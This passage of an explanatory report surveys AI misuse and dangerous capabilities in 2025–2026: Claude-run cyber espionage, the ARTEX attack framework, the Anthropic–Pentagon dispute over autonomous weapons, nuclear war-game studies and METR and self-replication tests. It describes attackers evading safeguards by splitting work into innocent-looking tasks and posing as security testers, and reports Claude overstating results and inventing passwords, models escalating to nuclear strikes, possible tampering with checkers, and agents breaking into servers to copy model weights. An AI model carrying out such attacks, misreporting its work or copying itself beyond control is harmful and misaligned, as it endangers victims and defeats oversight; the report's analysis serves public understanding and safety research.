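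The attackers' software split each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Once a person had entered a target, Claude mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

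Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. But people chose the targets and decided when to attack, whether to use the stolen passwords, and which data to take.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

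### The method spreads

By September 2026 many other attackers were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving state spies, criminals and a lone activist. A Russian espionage group had agents test whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware until they didn't. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates had agents examine network equipment, and in a month the agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws.

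Other companies reported similar activity. The security firm Check Point described an attacker who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies (Lee, 2026, *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*). Google found that in late 2025 attackers were getting "productivity gains" in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware, according to PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have warned that states are automating hacking tasks, up to whole campaigns.

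### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that run AI agents and were meant for authorised security testing. Attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

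The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) traces the history of ARTEX, the best known of these frameworks. ARTEX came out in July, and attackers adopted it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. By 24 November, a count had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, about 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers rather than attackers.

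On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI tools since at least October against governments, law enforcement and critical infrastructure around the world. It named no victims and gave no count. A few days earlier, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents", without distinguishing attempts from break-ins. People were still choosing the targets and overseeing the attacks. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI's warning uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the bureau to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

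Japan has better numbers, though they cover all breaches, not just those involving AI. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the privacy regulator's figures for unauthorised access to personal data. Organisations reported 303 incidents in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The totals imply an average of about 190 a month from April to August, so the daily rate in early October was about eight times as high.

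It is less clear how much of this was due to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, while Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) says only that this is "believed". The timing fits the spread of ARTEX, and the British and American warnings make AI a likely contributor. But the Japanese figures are much better evidence that breaches surged than that AI caused the surge.

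The number of organisations attacked can also be much larger than the number breached, as these campaigns show.

| Campaign | Source | Organisations targeted | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, September 2025 | Anthropic | about 30 | "a handful" |
| French-speaking activist, spring 2026 | Anthropic | 42 | at least 14 |
| Vapor Panda, a China-based group, October 2026 | The Hacker News | more than 200 | malware planted at 9 |

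### Familiar attacks, faster and cheaper

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. Anthropic also describes the attacks in its cases as familiar, involving stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Some attackers did find previously unknown flaws, but of kinds that defenders already knew about. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

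AI has mainly made attacks faster and cheaper. Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX to try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

When attacks take less effort, who is at risk can change even if the techniques stay the same. A small company with an old server may have been safe mainly because no skilled criminal would spend a week breaking into it. If an agent can do the work, the company becomes worth attacking. The NCSC believes that good security practice could still prevent nearly everything it has seen, and it finds the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

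Attackers have fairly recently begun targeting AI services themselves. They steal the digital keys that companies use to access a model, then run their own attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to make an AI company's automated testing system reveal its keys. The same criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

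More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step. An agent that tries to break into a thousand systems unsupervised may do less damage than a skilled spy who uses AI to break into the right one.

### The damage so far

Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, but often only after they had stolen a great deal of data. The Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. The Mexican attack exposed about 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report (Veiga, 2026), nonetheless describes Anthropic as having blocked efforts to misuse its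 models.

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks the NCSC saw also caused downtime. But officials attributed most of the widespread American disruptions in the weeks before the FBI warning to technical faults.

The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related fraud in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to Rankiteo's *FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center*. That is about 4% of the $20.87 billion that people reported losing to all cybercrime. The true share may be higher, because victims often can't tell that a voice or an email came from AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* makes this point about investment scams, where the FBI could confirm AI's role in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost.

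Propaganda has had less visible effect. A French advertising company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few real people seem to have engaged with them. In Anthropic's report, the operations that reached the most people relied on state media, such as radio and television, which already had an audience.

None of these reports traces a death or physical destruction to AI misuse. The closest any of the computer attacks came was at an energy company, where the intruders claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. Police have, however, found AI use in a few violent crimes. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT in his planning. American investigators said that the man who died bombing a California fertility clinic in May 2025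 had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Both explosions injured bystanders. Neither case shows that the attacker needed AI.

### Rockets and viruses

Anthropic also found that a group in northern Yemen had used several copies of Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because it hid its purpose and split the work between sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could use without Claude.

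Freelance developers in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the drones in combat.

The five biology cases are harder to judge. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher spent weeks with Claude planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, work that could help detect a dangerous strain early or help someone create one. Misuse classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted this researcher to two of its weakest, and the company judged that those two models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for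 research on relatives of the smallpox virus.

These cases fit the trials reasonably well. Trials found that AI helped people more with written biology tasks than with laboratory work, and the scientists Anthropic caught used it for plans, data analysis and grant applications. But the largest trials tested novices, and there is much less evidence about trained scientists like these. The Yemeni group got software from Claude but still had to make a rocket fly. One failed test is weak evidence that the physical work held the group back, because rockets often fail. In computer attacks, by contrast, AI carried out much of the operation itself.

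### What the reports miss

A company can observe only its own service, so Anthropic could only suspect that attackers were using other companies' models in the same way they used Claude. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer sees how they use it. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, points to attackers' use of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as evidence that models less advanced than the leading ones can still increase the threat considerably. If safeguards on closed models push attackers towards open ones, a company could see misuse of its own service fall while total misuse rises.

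The cases that companies publish aren't typical. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable and new. In a broader study, it examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the accounts were used to make offensive tools such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Even this sample leaves out attackers who escaped notice, and they may well be more skilled.

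Investigators can also struggle to tell who carried out an attack and whether they used AI. Stolen keys make an attacker's activity look like the victim's. Investigators may infer from an attack's speed that the attacker used AI agents, but ordinary automated tools are fast too.

Claims about how much AI helped are weaker still. Anthropic argues that lone operators ran campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. That is plausible, given how much work the agents did, but it is an investigator's estimate with no comparison group. ShinyHunters was carrying out large thefts before it had capable agents.

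Vendors and agencies also have reasons to publicise threats. Anthropic sells models for defence and argues for stronger safeguards, and a dramatic case helps with both. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who dismissed the September report as "more stuff that cannot be verified". Officials also compete for money and attention. The day before the FBI released a new cyber strategy, one of its officials described an "exponential increase" in attackers' use of AI, according to CyberScoop.

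Some of Anthropic's reporting has outside support, so the complaint that it can't be verified is only partly fair. Microsoft had independently described how the Russian group attacked hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, and outside researchers alerted Anthropic to one of the propaganda operations. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about such cases, since it is embarrassing to admit that a product helped rocket engineers. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's estimates of how much Claude contributed, because only the company has the conversations.

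Anthropic found that almost none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging, but while their safeguards may have worked, attackers may instead have chosen less protected models. Fable 5 had also been available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, so the field reports mostly describe what attackers did with models weaker than the best available. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If attackers get models that good, the damage up to 2026 will be a poor guide to later damage.

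## Military use, where destruction is the purpose

Criminals and spies have to get past a developer's safeguards to do harm with a model, but an army can buy access, and the law often allows it to kill with what it buys. A company that sells to the armed forces therefore can't rule out destructive use and can only try to limit how much the model decides.

### Who decides to fire

American policy distinguishes three levels of autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out:

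- **A person decides.** A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. People call this having a human "in the loop".
- **A person can veto.** A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. The human is "on the loop".
- **No person is involved after launch.** Once someone has activated a fully autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further intervention.

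The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, regulates all three through Directive 3000.09. The directive doesn't ban the third level, though many people assume it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. A commander can meet that requirement by studying the area, concluding that an attack would be lawful, and launching a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive also requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the department can rewrite it, but must tell Congress within 30 days.

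The categories are also less clear in practice. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If software lists 100 targets and an officer approves each in ten seconds, a person has selected every target, but the software has done most of the choosing. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the American military said that humans made the final decisions. That puts its tools at the first level, but it doesn't show how carefully those people checked the tools' output.

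### Weapons that already choose targets

Machines that pick their own targets are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a flying bomb from the 1990s, circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Many warships carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. These weapons work fairly well because their targets are easy to recognise. A radar's signals reveal its position, and little else approaches a ship as fast as a missile.

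Recognising a soldier or a truck among civilians is much harder. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the drones had chosen their targets or killed anyone, though newspapers called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

In Ukraine, the most common form of drone autonomy covers only the last part of a flight. A pilot steers the drone by video and marks a target. If jamming cuts the signal, software on the drone tracks the target and steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled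 test. Because a pilot marked the targets, they also don't show how often a drone would choose correctly by itself.

Some drones apparently go further. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian model, the V2U, that uses an onboard computer to search for and select targets. Ukraine's account of an enemy weapon needs some caution, though it had captured examples to examine. Both armies have a strong reason to develop such drones, because a drone that doesn't need a signal can keep working when signals are jammed.

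### Anthropic's two limits

These drones run fairly small image-recognition programs. In 2026 the main American argument about autonomous weapons was about much larger general-purpose models, and whether their makers can tell an army how to use them.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes terms that were looser than the public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

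In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them on principle.

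The government replied that commanders, not suppliers, make military decisions. It also feared that a supplier with objections might cause a system to fail during an operation. Two episodes increased its distrust. Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Then, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with a contractor, Palantir, about its technology's use in the operation. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

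On 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

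The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, and that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the department was free to buy from someone else.

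The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The 2018 law that applied there is broader, and the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under it without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

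The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. Anthropic can't switch off a Claude model that the military already has, but it does decide what the next one will be like. Every other developer has the same control over its own models, which makes the majority's argument uncomfortably broad. Anthropic differed from the others in refusing to sign. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the government on roughly this ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may decline the military's business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an essential supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

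Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted the court would probably agree. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

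### What the other developers signed

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses OpenAI won't permit: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The published clause on weapons is weaker than that list. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch, so the clause may not forbid much by itself.

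OpenAI's technical limits are more substantial. The military reaches the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own classifiers on them, and staff with security clearances are involved. A drone that has lost its signal can't use a cloud model. But a cloud model could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected, and preventing that would depend on the classifiers and the staff. Outsiders can't check how well these safeguards work, as The Intercept (2026) complained. OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance on 2 March, after critics called its protections misleading.

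Google followed in April with a Pentagon deal for "any lawful government purpose". The full terms are classified, but an anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* said they give Google no veto. The Next Web describes the deal's limits as advisory and reports that the government can ask for changes to the safety settings.

| Developer | Limit on autonomous weapons | How the developer can enforce it |
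|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Prohibited | Contract only |
| OpenAI | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | Contract, cloud-only access, classifiers, cleared staff |
| Google (reported) | Not without "appropriate human oversight and control" | No veto |

Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. A similar revolt in 2018 had made Google give up its work on drone footage for Project Maven, but this time management did not give in (Fortune, 2026). However, Google had quietly left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

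### Can a developer refuse a state?

A developer can withhold its own model from a use it objects to, at least if it can withstand the consequences, but it can't stop a state from turning to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and within about two months OpenAI and Google had both signed agreements. A common position among the leading developers would have been harder to get around, although a government could still try to compel them or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

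The episode is also a narrower test than it first appears. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, so Anthropic was refusing a future use. Its terms for cyber operations show that it was not refusing to take part in military force. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's products, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using its Mythos model by the time of the spring court hearings.

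The department has since moved further towards autonomy. In June Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command.

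### The talks at the United Nations

A treaty might restrict military uses of AI even if one company can't. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Many favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulating the rest, for example by limiting the targets, area and duration of an attack.

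The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and in November 2025 its disarmament committee backed a resolution on the subject by 156 votes to 5. But the United States and Russia were among the five, and a treaty without them would not cover two of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

The group of experts under the convention had until a review conference in November 2026 to set out elements of a possible agreement. A text accepted there would bind only the countries that later ratified it. No treaty specifically limiting autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026.

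### Armed robots that walk

The Terminator is a humanoid robot. Real humanoid prototypes can walk over moderately rough ground, carry loads and handle objects made for human hands. Foundation, an American start-up that wants to sell humanoids to armies, sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. Humanoids are still far from being able to fight through a building unaided. They still fall, and their batteries typically last a few hours.

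Robots on wheels and tracks are much further along. They carry ammunition, bring back the wounded and sometimes mount machine guns. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. People steered them remotely. Armies have little military reason to give such a machine legs and a face, since a cheap drone can kill the same soldier and is harder to hit. Armies do want armed robots, as in the film, but these robots look little like the film's.

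### AI and nuclear weapons

Skynet's power came from its control of nuclear missiles. Several nuclear powers have a stated policy of keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons with people. The United States, Britain and France each made this commitment in 2022, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision. The following month Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

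These statements are valuable but hard to verify, and they cover the decision to launch more clearly than the information used to make it. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning may rely heavily on whatever system assessed the threat, so AI could influence a nuclear decision without having the authority to make it.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large war-game studies of what language models would do with such authority. In every game, eight copies of one model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models ten times in each of three starting situations, for a total of about 150 games. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

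Kenneth Payne of King's College London got a more alarming result in February 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, one intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never gave in.

The 95% figure does not measure the chance that a model would start a nuclear war. The models may have identified the scenario as a game, where nobody dies, and much of their training material on nuclear crises comes from strategists and novelists who write about escalation. The designers also chose the crises and included nuclear weapons among the options. People escalate in war games too, so the figure means little without a comparison to human players facing the same crises. Max Lamparth and colleagues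 made that kind of comparison in 2024, using 214 national security experts and a fictional conflict between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they shifted with small changes in the scenario.

That instability is a better argument against letting a model decide than any single rate of escalation. A government can't rely on a system whose choice between talking and bombing depends on how someone worded the briefing. It also matters when a model only advises, because an officer under pressure may not notice that a slightly different question would have produced the opposite advice.

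## Tests of how much harm AI agents could do on their own

An AI agent that nobody had put in charge of weapons would have to do damage with its own abilities and keep itself running while people tried to stop it. Researchers separately test several of the abilities it would need. They also measure how long and difficult a task an agent can finish without help.

### How a capability test works

A typical test puts an agent in a sandbox with a goal, some tools and a program that checks the result. The best-known set of such tests is METR's, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the scoring. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each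 task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as tampering with the checking program.

Agents generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this pattern, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the agent's predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%. If b were 1, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as h and 20% of tasks four times as long as h.

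OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 could work alone for two hours. The people METR timed were new to each project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less than two hours for the same task.

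A model's time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of tasks, on which the same GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes.

### Why the latest values are uncertain

On METR's figures from January 2026, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three months if the count starts in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February and scored about 12 hours. By March, Cotra had raised her forecast to more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

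The 12-hour figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and it needs such tasks to find a model's limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

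If the trend since February had continued at the rates METR measured, the best horizon in early December 2026 would be between 60 and 130 hours. The existing tasks can't confirm this extrapolation.

Several people have checked how much the results depend on METR's methods.

- The human times are uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%.
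- METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times could move any single horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- Equal multiples aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

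So the rapid growth is well established, but the exact horizon of any recent model isn't.

Adding longer tasks won't fully solve the problem. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is hard to divide between people, but a month-long project can usually be split into smaller jobs. An agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by giving parts of them to copies of itself. Its time horizon would then be a poor measure of how large a project it could complete. She doubts that dividing the work this way would succeed completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

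### Work that is hard to check

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A program can check whether code runs, but only experts can judge a research plan, and they are slow and disagree with one another.

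In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers marked. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI models also fall short on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on jobs its staff give them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal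 figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation itself, but it is too large to ignore.

An agent acting on its own would probably also need money. In spring 2026, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access and $5,000 and told it to make as much money as it could in four days. It made nothing across four runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

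These results are reassuring about agents that have to earn money legally, but less so about agents that steal, because an agent using stolen keys, as some criminals do, wouldn't need to run a profitable shop.

### Breaking into computers

Agents are much better at hacking than at running a shop, partly because a hacking attempt gives a quick and clear result. An agent can see that an attempt failed and try again.

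Testers measure how well AI agents can hack on their own by using simulated networks, where an agent has to complete a long series of steps to reach its target. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on one of these networks in July 2026. By December, two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, so hacking tests, like time-horizon tests, are becoming too easy to measure the limits of the strongest models.

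Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public, has had the most scrutiny. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. A model that is good at exploiting known flaws is most dangerous to organisations that are slow to install patches, while one that finds new flaws also threatens careful organisations.

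### Copying itself to other machines

An AI system that can copy itself to other computers is harder to stop than one that exists on a single computer, because people have to find and disable every copy.

In 2025 AISI's RepliBench tested four groups of skills an AI agent would need to copy itself: obtaining resources, taking a model's weights, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. But RepliBench tested each skill separately, so it couldn't show whether one agent could complete all the steps in sequence.

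*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reported that some models could do both. The agent had to break into a server, obtain its login details, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded only if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Type and release | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
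|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed, May 2025 | 36 of 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed, November 2025 | 37 of 43 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed, February 2026 | 36 of 40 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Closed, August 2025 | 47 of 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed, November 2025 | 85 of 127 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed, March 2026 | 36 of 82 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 47 of 124 | 9 (19%) |
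| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 of 59 | 16 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs where the model refused. That is right for a capability test, since a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task, but it makes the rates higher than someone using an unmodified model would see. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of runs.

Air and colleagues gave the closed models the weights of the open Qwen model to copy, because the closed models' own weights are on their developers' servers. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it breaks into a server and installs a model there. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, which would probably be much harder.

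The open models copied their own weights, and some of the copies then attacked other machines. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes with no further help, and each copy broke into the next machine by a different route. In repeated tests, however, the larger Qwen model succeeded only 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third.

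A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody shuts it down. At a 6% success rate, that takes about 17 attempts per copy. This might be easy on a network nobody monitors, but 17 noisy break-ins would give an alert security team many chances to notice.

The targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and each had the expensive chips needed to run a large model, which few neglected web servers have. The experiment showed that the whole sequence is possible, but not that a model could spread across today's internet.

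Developers have given this ability less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but no longer did by 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects releases. Those decisions look harder to defend now that one family of models has gone from 6% to 81% in a year.

### How the tests can mislead

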